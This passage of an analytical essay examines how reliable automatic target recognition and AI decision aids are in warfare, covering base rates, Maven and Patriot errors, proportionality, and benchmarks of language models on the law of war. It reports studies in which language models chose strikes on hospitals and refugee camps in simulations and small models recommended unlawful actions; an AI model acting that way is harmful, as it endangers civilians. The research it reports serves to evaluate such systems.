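The share of alarms that are correct is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (the share of vehicles that are military), *h* is the share of military vehicles that the system flags and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake. Here that is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 0.28. A commander who hears that the system is 95 per cent accurate may assume that 95 of every 100 alarms are real, when nearly three-quarters are false. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading,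 because a program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be right 98 per cent of the time without finding any military vehicles.

One remedy for false alarms is to check every alarm again. If a second, equally accurate system examines the 68 flagged vehicles, it should confirm about 18 of the military ones and only two or three of the civilian ones. About 88 per cent of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the two systems together miss two military vehicles instead of one.

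That result holds only if the two systems make mistakes independently. Suppose 24 of the 49 wrongly flagged vehicles are flatbed trucks carrying pipes, which look like rocket tubes on any overhead camera. The second system will flag those 24 again. It clears nearly all the others, but only about 42 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. If both systems always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 28 per cent.

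A second network trained on the same pictures is therefore a poor check, and so is an analyst who has already seen the first system's label. A sensor that detects something else, such as heat or radio signals, would be better, as would an observer on the ground who can see the pipes.

People make the base-rate mistake even without software. In RAND's hypothetical, a commander destroys the wrong white Jeep. His report describing the enemy officials' car may be accurate, but he wrongly infers that a Jeep matching the description must be theirs. If 40 Jeeps in the district match it and he knows nothing else about them, each has a 1 in 40 chance of carrying the officials.

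Software could help the commander by counting the matching Jeeps and displaying the number, but a recognition system does this only if someone builds it to. Otherwise it would give all 40 Jeeps a high score, and if the district had only one camera, he would see one high-scoring Jeep and might never learn about the rest.

### What the published figures measure

Maven has the best-known accuracy figures of any military recognition system. In late 2017 the Pentagon sent the first version of Maven to the Middle East to pick out objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that, a week into those trials, the system identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing lower accuracy. As Air Force Times summarises the data, Maven identified objects correctly about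 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

The drop from 80 to 60 per cent doesn't show that Maven got worse, since the tests may have involved different objects in different places. The 2024 figures are also out of date, because developers have had years to retrain the software. They remain useful as a rare direct comparison between the software and people, in which people did better.

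According to more recent numbers from Manson, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 with them. Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision and do not find targets in images. The fivefold increase is therefore no evidence that the vision software has become better at distinguishing a launcher from a tanker.

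Even at the human accuracy rate, most alarms would be false when targets are rare. If analysts were right 84 per cent of the time about both military and civilian vehicles, they would flag about 17 of the 20 military vehicles near the village and 157 civilian ones, so fewer than one in ten of their alarms would be correct. Analysts can do better when they have time to see where a truck came from and who unloads it. A machine could also combine such clues if it had them.

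Heller (2023) quotes the legal scholar Elliot Winter's view that machines now recognise targets as well as people do, and supports it with two companies' claims of about 95 per cent accuracy. Schwarz and Renic rightly object that even honest company figures come from very limited settings. But the figures would prove little about a village even if they held there, because in the calculation above, 95 per cent accuracy produced 49 false alarms and 19 correct ones.

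False alarms would be an even bigger problem for PatScan, the shopping-mall scanner behind one of the figures. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 carries a gun and the scanner is right 95 per cent of the time for both armed and unarmed visitors. Only about one alarm in 500 would be correct. A guard can check an alarm by asking the visitor to open a bag, which isn't possible when the response is a missile strike.

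A single accuracy figure cannot settle whether machines identify targets more reliably than people, because accuracy depends on base rates. This is not evidence that people are better, since base rates affect both. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues more broadly that a weapon's reliability depends on where it is used and who uses it. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often in the hands of a marine who keeps the sand out. The article concludes that we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, at a particular task in a particular place. This fits Heller's own standard, and it means that a state would have to run a great many tests.

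### Automatic targeting in Ukraine

Much of the automation on Ukrainian attack drones tracks a target that the operator has already picked, for example if jamming later cuts the radio link. Tracking a chosen tank is far easier than deciding which of many shapes is a tank.

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. The software gives a tank under netting a lower score than one in the open, so a developer who wants to catch more camouflaged tanks has to lower the threshold, which also causes more false alarms from sheds, wrecks and delivery vans.

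Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final command to strike to an operator. Matviyuk's company does so partly to protect civilians. But he wants operators to do less and less of the work, and he thinks automatic targeting is effective in massive offensives, where the targets are not camouflaged.

Matviyuk sells these systems, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. But his estimate does not come from a controlled test, and a company that let its drones choose their own targets might not tell a reporter.

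### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, set a similar limit. It had supplied Claude to the Pentagon for uses including intelligence analysis and planning, but its contracts had never covered fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then said it would contract only with AI companies that agreed to any lawful use of their models.

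Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said that such weapons might still prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

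Anthropic's statement gives no error rates, so readers have to decide how far to trust the company. Anthropic knows its own models well and was risking government business, which makes its warning more believable, but it also benefits from a reputation for caution. The claim concerns general-purpose models like Claude, so it is little evidence of how reliable a narrow system that spots missiles on radar would be.

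*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, explains why vehicle classifiers and generative models need separate treatment. Operators can in principle check whether a classifier was right and retrain it if it was wrong, but generative models that analyse intelligence or help plan operations are harder to judge this way. In practice, even checking a classifier depends on someone finding out what the vehicle was, and a strike may leave little to examine.

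The Pentagon's answer concerned a different kind of reliability, whether Claude would cooperate when the military needed it. On 3 March the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary) designated Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's account of the later court case, sets out the evidence the government relied on. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

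A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September that that fear was reasonable. In August, a California court had struck down a parallel designation of Anthropic under another statute, finding it unlawful retaliation against the company for speaking out. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

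Amodei worried that a model would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon worried that it would refuse to help attack the correct one. The same model could have both problems. A commander can't use a ruling about refusals to judge how often Claude would mistake a bus for a launcher.

### Missile defence and the Patriot in 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though missile defence seems much better suited to machines. A ballistic missile is far faster than an airliner and follows a different path, and the defenders may have only seconds to react.

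On 23 March a Patriot near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just the threat known to be in Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide. Like the operators in the later experiment who were misled by an early clue, they did not overcome a wrong first impression.

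Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

Base rates help explain this. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot units had engaged during the campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. If each flight had given the system one chance to go wrong, an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 would have produced about four attacks on friendly planes.

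The Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which firing automatically makes sense, but in Iraq it operated among many friendly aircraft. The same radar and software would have been much safer in a real missile barrage with no friendly planes in the area. Approval for "missile defence" in general is therefore too broad, because the danger depends on what else is in the sky.

### Open water and city streets

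The US military is trying to use the same arithmetic at sea. In a war with China, commanders could declare an area of ocean a battle zone and give commercial ships time to leave. People in the field have argued to Manson that software would then be good enough if it could detect something in the area, even if it couldn't tell which ship it was.

The table compares this with the village, assuming that 900 of 1,000 vessels in the box are hostile. It uses the worked example's accuracy of 95 per cent, the human analysts' 84 per cent and Maven's 60 per cent, and applies each equally to hostile and civilian objects.

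| Accuracy on both kinds | Correct alarms near the village (20 of 1,000 military) | Correct alarms in the cleared sea (900 of 1,000 hostile) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 99% |
| 84% | 10% | 98% |
| 60% | 3% | 93% |

The mediocre system with 60 per cent accuracy looks excellent at sea mainly because most vessels left in the box are enemy ships. Someone who attacked every vessel there without looking would be right 90 per cent of the time. Nearly all the protection comes from people deciding where to fight and clearing the area beforehand. If fishing crews do not hear the warning, or have nowhere else to go, that protection disappears and the software will not restore it. The commander's own ships also have to stay out of the box.

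Recognition at sea is also less advanced than this plan suggests. According to Manson, automatic target recognition has not yet worked on the American drones meant for such a war. Developers trained Maven's algorithms on images of Chinese vessels, and in a demonstration the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The effort then faltered, partly because algorithms were late and hard to fit onto many kinds of drone.

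*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes how a weapon that works in a simple setting can hit the wrong target where military and civilian objects are mixed. An anti-radiation missile generally seeks the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot distinguish military transmitters from civilian ones. It does what its users want among enemy radar stations in open country, but near a town it may destroy a civilian transmitter while working exactly as designed. According to the article, the people who chose to fire it there are to blame.

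Cities combine most of these difficulties. Military vehicles are rare among civilian ones, walls and awnings hide things from cameras, and fighters may dress and drive like everyone else. People also do badly under these conditions, as they did in Kabul, but vendors' 95 per cent figures don't show that a machine would do better.

Software may do more good in a city by looking for civilians than for targets. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests using object identification to watch the area around a target and send an alert if more people appear. A false alarm usually only delays the strike, although a delay can be deadly if the target is a launcher about to fire. The greater risk is that a crew will treat the absence of an alert as proof that the area is empty when people have only gone indoors.

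## Whether a machine can weigh civilian harm against military advantage

A program that watches for people near a target can at best help count who might die. Even if the count is correct, somebody must still decide whether, for example, destroying rockets in a warehouse justifies endangering six people next door. Human Rights Watch says that autonomous weapons "would lack the human judgment to weigh proportionality". Its argument concerns the right to life, but critics make a similar one about the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

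The philosopher Maciek Zając, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, divides proportionality into three judgements: an estimate of civilian harm, an estimate of military advantage, and a decision about whether the harm is excessive. A machine could be very good at calculating a blast's effects and how many people are present, yet still have no basis for deciding whether the harm is excessive.

### Estimating civilian harm

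American planners already estimate much of the civilian harm by calculation. In an invented example, planners want to destroy a warehouse, and three houses stand within reach of the smallest bomb that would do it. Occupancy tables give five people per house at night and two by day, and the planners expect the bomb to kill 40 per cent of the people in those houses. The estimate is then 3 × 5 × 0.4 = 6 deaths at night and 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 by day. The real calculation also multiplies the people within reach by the share likely to be hurt. It doesn't need artificial intelligence, but a computer can repeat it in seconds for fifty combinations of bomb, fuse and hour.

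If displaced relatives have moved in and each house now holds twelve people, the same bomb would kill about 14 people at night instead of 6. Recent images or phone signals could help correct the tables, although counting phones would miss most small children.

The calculation also relies on the target having been identified correctly. If the warehouse is recorded as holding only rockets but families are sheltering inside, the estimate will include the neighbours but not the families. A better blast model would not have saved Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul, because the operators were wrong about who he was.

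Some effects are missing from the calculation. The version of the American method published in 2012 does not account for secondary explosions, which planners cannot predict consistently. In a building full of rockets, the secondary explosion could easily do more damage than the bomb. Destroying a power station may kill hospital patients days later and miles outside the blast radius.

An average can also hide how widely the possible death tolls vary, which is what commanders most need to know. An estimate of six deaths could mean that about six people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 5 per cent chance that the bomb hits a wedding and kills 120. A program could show the whole range if somebody asked for it and had data on events such as weddings.

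Most of these faults are epistemic limits, so this is the part of the judgement where the case for automation is strongest.

### Estimating military advantage

Destroying the warehouse matters because of what the brigade would otherwise do with the rockets. Suppose there are 40 rockets, the brigade would fire half of them before the front line moves, and one in ten of those fired would hit something important. The strike then prevents two damaging hits. But if the brigade can bring 40 more rockets from the next town by Thursday, the strike may only delay those hits.

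Engineers can test a bomb on a range and compare the damage with their prediction, but nobody can observe the rocket attacks that a strike prevented. Programs and commanders therefore both have few reliable examples of military advantage to learn from, however many past strikes they can draw on.

Lawyers also argue about what belongs in the estimate. The treaty requires a "concrete and direct" military advantage. An expert meeting on proportionality held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent one session on how to define the relevant advantage and another on whether protecting the attacker's own forces is relevant. A person can reach a decision while leaving that second question vague, but a programmer has to settle it, because the software will either include the safety of those forces in the calculation or leave it out.

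Software also needs a measurable proxy for military advantage, and a bad one can be dangerous. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, a test of language models in military decisions, warn that a system rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating old mistakes about attrition. McNamara's body count in Vietnam was such a measure, and people misused it without computers.

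### Why "excessive" has no common unit

If a program has good estimates of harm and advantage, the simplest rule it could apply is that an attack is excessive when *H* > *kA*. Here *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* is a score for military advantage, and *k* is the number of deaths that one point of advantage can justify.

If the staff score destroying the rockets at 3 out of 10 and *k* is 2, the rule allows up to six deaths. If *k* is 1, it allows only three. The program can make this comparison instantly, but no fact about the warehouse determines *k*. The scale for *A* is arbitrary too, since scoring the rockets at 30 out of 100 would require a *k* one-tenth as large to give the same answer.

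In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a professor of public policy at the Hebrew University, asks what coefficient should convert military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. He answers, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". He and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it.

The comparison is still difficult when both sides are counted in lives. Suppose the rockets would probably kill 20 people in a town tomorrow. The staff could compare six deaths with 20, but they would still have to decide whether a nearly certain death next door counts the same as a probable one in the town, and whether an army may put its own civilians first. For many targets, such as a headquarters or a bridge, they could estimate the lives saved only through a long chain of guesses.

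Even without a value for *k*, software can help a commander take precautions by searching for strikes that would kill fewer people for the same military advantage. If the same bomb would destroy the same rockets by day and by night, but would kill 2.4 people on average by day and 6 by night, the daytime strike is better at every exchange rate between deaths and advantage. The exchange rate matters again when the strike that kills fewer people also achieves less, for instance if the brigade will have moved half the rockets by morning.

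### What a casualty limit settles

Armed forces put numbers on acceptable civilian harm. In the American military, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian casualties at which a strike needs higher-level approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal for two past values. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the secretary of defence or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the cut-off for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

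Such a limit determines who can approve a strike. A field commander in Iraq could approve one estimated to cause 29 deaths, but not 31. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) carried a simpler illustration, in which 10 deaths require a major's approval, 100 a colonel's and 1,000 a general's.

The limit doesn't determine whether the strike is lawful. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one parked truck would surely be excessive, while killing 31 to stop a missile about to hit a city might not be. Aaron O'Connell, a retired Marine colonel who teaches at the University of Texas, said in the same radio report that a hypothetical reasonable person still has to judge whether 20, 200 or 2,000 deaths would be acceptable. He called this "a pretty loose standard".

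A limit on each strike also does not cap total deaths. Ten strikes with an estimate of 29 deaths each could kill 290 people without any request for approval leaving the theatre. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a research institute in The Hague, uses the cut-off value as an example of how numbers can overshadow humanitarian concerns. It expresses the fear that the speed and scale of AI decision-support systems will make this worse.

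That fear seems reasonable, because a program can easily treat a limit on an officer's authority as permission for any harm below it. An officer who sees an estimate of 12 civilian deaths and a limit of 30 can still ask whether destroying the truck is worth 12 lives. Arkin's ethical governor would not take this into account unless somebody had also given it a lower limit for trucks.

### How much experts disagree

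If experienced people reliably agreed on when civilian harm becomes excessive, engineers could try to copy their answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. The team also included Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Skerker, who is one of the philosophers behind the martial contract. They surveyed 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and was asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

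The experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded to the features of the cases that ought to matter, and they did better than the lay people. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing with one another on the answers. De Wijze and colleagues conclude that the principle may not reliably protect civilians even when both sides try to obey it.

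Nationality seems to matter. The Israel Democracy Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans in how far they agreed, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers. These findings come from answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show how either army behaves.

Part of the disagreement may come from the method. People who read a short scenario have to imagine the details it leaves out, and they may imagine different ones. A real commander has more information and a lawyer to discuss it with. But other evidence suggests that values matter too. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* surveyed 331 lawyers and legal academics about the targeted killing of suspected terrorists. Their judgements responded to relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideology.

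Two officers can agree that a rocket store justifies more risk to civilians than a truck and that ten deaths are worse than five, yet one would accept five civilian deaths to destroy the rockets and the other thirty. They rank strikes in the same order but set different limits on acceptable harm. The experiment's findings on sensitivity and agreement fit this explanation fairly well but do not prove it. If it is right, software could learn from experts which of two strikes is harder to justify, but not how many civilian deaths are too many for a given target.

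Averaging the experts' answers would not help either. If half of them would accept no deaths and the other half would accept 20, a program trained to match them might output 10, a figure they all reject.

In a follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the same scholars say that this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give commanders practical guidance. They suggest understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or totals. This approach would appeal to people who value moral investment, but it would help the six neighbours less, since one commander of excellent character might still set the limit at five and another at thirty.

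### Testing language models on the law

Researchers have recently begun to test how language models handle the law of war, in some cases by checking whether they refuse obviously unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 prompts seeking help with violations, such as targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best more than 98 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether a model can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because refusing such requests requires no weighing.

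Other tests check whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military documents. The best models scored 95.4 per cent and the weakest 81.1 per cent.

One of the published sample questions asks for the main constraint on a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. One wrong option is that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful, and another is that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. The correct option restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. A high score shows that the model could pass a basic course, which also covers subjects unrelated to killing, as in a sample question about an officer's financial disclosure form.

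Drinkall instead looked at what models do when they can choose targets. In October 2025 he published the results of 90 simulated air wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each simulation was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and one model played six anonymous countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Half of the 30 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power plant.

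| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The region made little difference to how often models hit civilian targets. The choice of model mattered more, although with only 30 simulations each, the number of civilian strikes differed reliably only between LLaMA and Gemini.

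The share of simulations with a civilian strike makes such strikes sound more common than they were, because the six countries could together take up to 252 actions in each simulation. LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation was therefore at least 1 in every 73 actions. That rate is still alarming when the actions include bombing a hospital, and it would be unacceptable in a human staff officer.

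Drinkall also measured what he calls tolerance of civilian harm. He assigned each type of civilian or dual-use strike a fixed number of deaths based on the average of three historical attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The strikes that models chose averaged 16.5 deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. Over whole simulations, the average was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini.

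These figures can show that a model switched from striking bridges to striking railway stations as a war went on, but not that it accepted excessive harm, because they leave out the military advantage of each strike. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may also have encouraged violence. He had no human players for comparison, so the study does not show whether officers with the same menu would have done better or worse. The models are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to newer ones.

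Li and colleagues came closer to testing the weighing itself in March 2026. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Some involved human shields, protected buildings or proportionality. They scored each model on how often it recommended something lawful when it had an opportunity to recommend breaking the law. The leading commercial models mostly recommended lawful actions, while small models meant to run on field equipment recommended unlawful ones in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Models did worse when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit weaker hardware, and better when they wrote out their reasoning first.

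Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. This works well for questions such as whether a hospital has protection. It works less well for close questions of proportionality, because of the disagreement that De Wijze and colleagues found. A model that disagrees with two experts might agree with two others, so a high score on these questions would show that the model resembles its annotators.

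### A simulation with assumed inputs

A joint assessment by a person and a machine might seem better. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates one for an invented operation in which a cyberattack would shut down a coastal city's air-defence servers for an hour so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and shipping control systems.

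The researchers simulated the team with equations, and no officer or AI system took part. Numbers between 0 and 1 represent the team's state. The person's expertise starts at 0.50, the AI's competence at 0.40, trust at 0.40, shared awareness of the situation at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The AI's authority changes at a rate of 0.45 times trust, plus 0.35 times shared awareness, minus 0.25 times uncertainty. This rate is 0.18 at the start, so authority grows. Later in the simulation, trust collapses and the AI loses its authority.

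In Maathuis and Cools's simulation, the proportionality score was above zero for only 44 per cent of the planning hour, which they treat as a reason to delay, cancel or replan the attack. This figure follows from starting values and equations that they chose. It does not measure how often human-machine teams judge correctly, and the law contains no such score.

One especially odd assumption in the model is that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the advantage falls below zero when the operator stops trusting the AI. Silencing the air defences should be worth the same to the pilots whoever planned the attack. The simulation may help researchers think about how trust and workload affect each other, but it is not evidence that a team with an AI would weigh harm better than a commander alone.

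### Consistency and correctness

A supporter of automation could argue that even an imperfect rule is better than experts who cannot agree. This argument has some merit, because a family's safety shouldn't depend on which officer is on duty, and a program with a fixed *k* would treat two similar families alike. Anyone allowed to inspect the program could also see its value of *k*.

But a program can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always allows a thousand deaths to destroy a truck. If its designers set *k* too high, every strike will repeat their mistake, whereas a force of varied commanders will include some who refuse. The language models tested so far aren't reliably consistent either. In Drinkall's simulations, GPT-4o bombed civilian targets in some runs and not in others, and a ministry that picked LLaMA over Gemini would have been choosing a model more prone to hitting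 them, perhaps without knowing it.

Human Rights Watch's appeal to human judgement has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't establish that commanders judge well. Perhaps no formula captures proportionality, and Bo may be right that applying the law takes judgement about context and values. But officers in the experiment understood the principle and still could not agree on what it allowed, so there was no single human standard to measure a machine against.

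People and programs should both be able to handle the extreme cases. Hardly anyone would defend destroying a full block of flats to kill one sentry, and a program could stop such a strike by applying a high limit on civilian harm, provided nobody treats the limit as permission for any strike that falls below it. In the many cases in between, somebody still has to choose *k*, and a ministry that chooses it in advance for thousands of strikes doesn't know who lives beside a particular warehouse.

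Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's programme on national security and democracy, responds to the disagreement by proposing that applying the proportionality rule should focus on what the force did before deciding to attack and how it investigated the harm afterwards. Software could help without making the decision, by recording the estimate of civilian deaths, the advantage the commander expected and the alternatives the staff rejected. Investigators could then find that a brigade had accepted six deaths to destroy one rocket store in March but refused to accept three for a similar one in April. Some armies have a reason not to keep such records, because investigators might also find that the brigade had regularly accepted 29 deaths to destroy a truck.

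## Whether caring about the outcome improves the decision

An officer who knows that investigators may later compare the strikes he approved with those he refused has a reason to decide carefully. People who think moral investment saves lives also expect someone who feels the weight of killing to check harder, notice facts the rules don't cover and sometimes show mercy. Psychologists have done the most research on the first of these influences, the expectation of having to explain one's decisions.

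### Having to justify a decision

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature on when expecting to justify a judgement to someone else reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and do not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

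Without those conditions, people find easier ways to cope. In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the prediction that people who know their audience's views will move towards them, while people who have already committed to a position will focus on defending it. They expected only people who were uncommitted and unsure what the audience wanted to think harder about objections.

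People in one headquarters can have all of these reactions to the same warehouse file. If the commander has complained that his staff find too few rocket stores, an analyst can please him by finding one. If she wrote last week that the warehouse holds rockets, his questions may lead her to look for more trucks. But if a newly arrived lawyer whose opinions nobody knows asks for an explanation before anyone has signed, somebody might read the aid schedule.

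In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their hypothesis. In other experiments, accountable people stuck with failing investments or let nearly worthless clues distract them. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) found that advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting sometimes stressed information that would please the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A targeting board is very different from an advertising meeting, but military staff also tend to know what their superiors want.

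The effect of accountability also depends on whether people answer for how they decided or for what happened. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their method, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest. Those who answered for accuracy were more accurate than those who answered for method, and their lead grew over time, but forecasters who answered for method shared knowledge that was more useful to others.

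This is good evidence that accountability can improve judgement under uncertainty. It is much weaker evidence for moral investment, because nobody would die if the forecasters were wrong. The forecasters needed a reason to be accurate and feedback on whether they had been, and commanders often lack the feedback even though they have the reason. The reasonable commander standard also means that commanders are judged mainly on their method, and being judged on method helped less in the tournament.

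Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their results and people held accountable for their method. Accountability for results seemed to matter more in complex tasks and accountability for method in simple ones, but findings varied so much between experiments that this split is tentative.

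Armed forces that judged officers on results would also have to stop them from gaming the score. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers of intelligence analysts could inflate accuracy scores by adding easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right". A brigade could similarly improve its score by recording dead farmers as insurgents.

Improving people's judgement of facts may not improve their judgement of values either. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that neither kind of accountability reduced people's tendency to let their own interests bias their judgements of moral character. A commander might therefore describe the six people next door more accurately in his report and still give them too little weight.

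### More caution or better judgement

Israeli psychologists have come closest to testing how accountability and moral emotion affect decisions to shoot. In *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022) asked 73 Jewish Israeli students how much guilt and shame they would feel if their side accidentally killed civilians while stopping an attack. A day or two later, the students read eight short scenarios, based on real events, about people who might be attackers, and decided whether to shoot each one with intent to kill. Half the students expected a researcher to interview them about their reasons, and the others were promised anonymity.

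Students who expected the interview chose to shoot about one fewer person out of eight. Among the anonymous students, those who had predicted more shame were less willing to shoot. Accountability made the biggest difference to students who expected little shame, perhaps because the others were already cautious. Predicted guilt had no clear effect, which is a difficulty for the case for moral investment. In this research, guilt is about responsibility for a wrong and shame is about damage to the group's image, so the emotion that seemed to help was the one more closely tied to reputation.

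In a second study, researchers prompted a sense of accountability in Israeli soldiers and officers by having them describe military debriefings they had been through. The prompt again made people who expected little shame more cautious. But the soldiers expected less shame than the students had, and those who expected more shame were not reliably more careful.

The experiment measured caution rather than accuracy. In seven of the eight scenarios, the researchers counted any decision to shoot as an error, so a student who refused to shoot anyone would have done very well. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the difference with analysts trying to spot countries secretly building nuclear weapons. If accountability only makes the analysts demand more evidence before raising an alarm, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real programmes.

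The same thing can happen with buildings. Suppose a commander forms an impression of how military each building looks, on a scale where civilian buildings average 0 and rocket stores average 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The commander approves a strike on any building that scores above a threshold.

| Commander | Civilian buildings wrongly approved | Rocket stores wrongly spared |
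|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1 | 16% | 16% |
| More cautious: threshold of 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Better at telling them apart: rocket stores average 3, threshold of 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Caution alone more than halves the wrongful approvals but nearly doubles the number of rocket stores left standing. That may well be the right choice, especially if the rockets are unlikely to hit anyone. But an engineer can give a program the same caution by raising its threshold. If people have an advantage that is harder to copy, it must be that caring helps them tell a rocket store from a shelter, and the Israeli experiment did not test that.

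### Anger in Iraq

People who care about civilians also care about their friends, and in war the two can conflict. Between August and October 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, asking about battlefield ethics for the first time. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that about 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The same was true of those who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem.

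The Sun Journal reported that 62 per cent of the soldiers and 66 per cent of the Marines knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty in their own team, so many of them had reason to be angry. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. These answers are a problem for the claim that human involvement protects civilians, because it depends on soldiers valuing civilians' lives, not just being able to.

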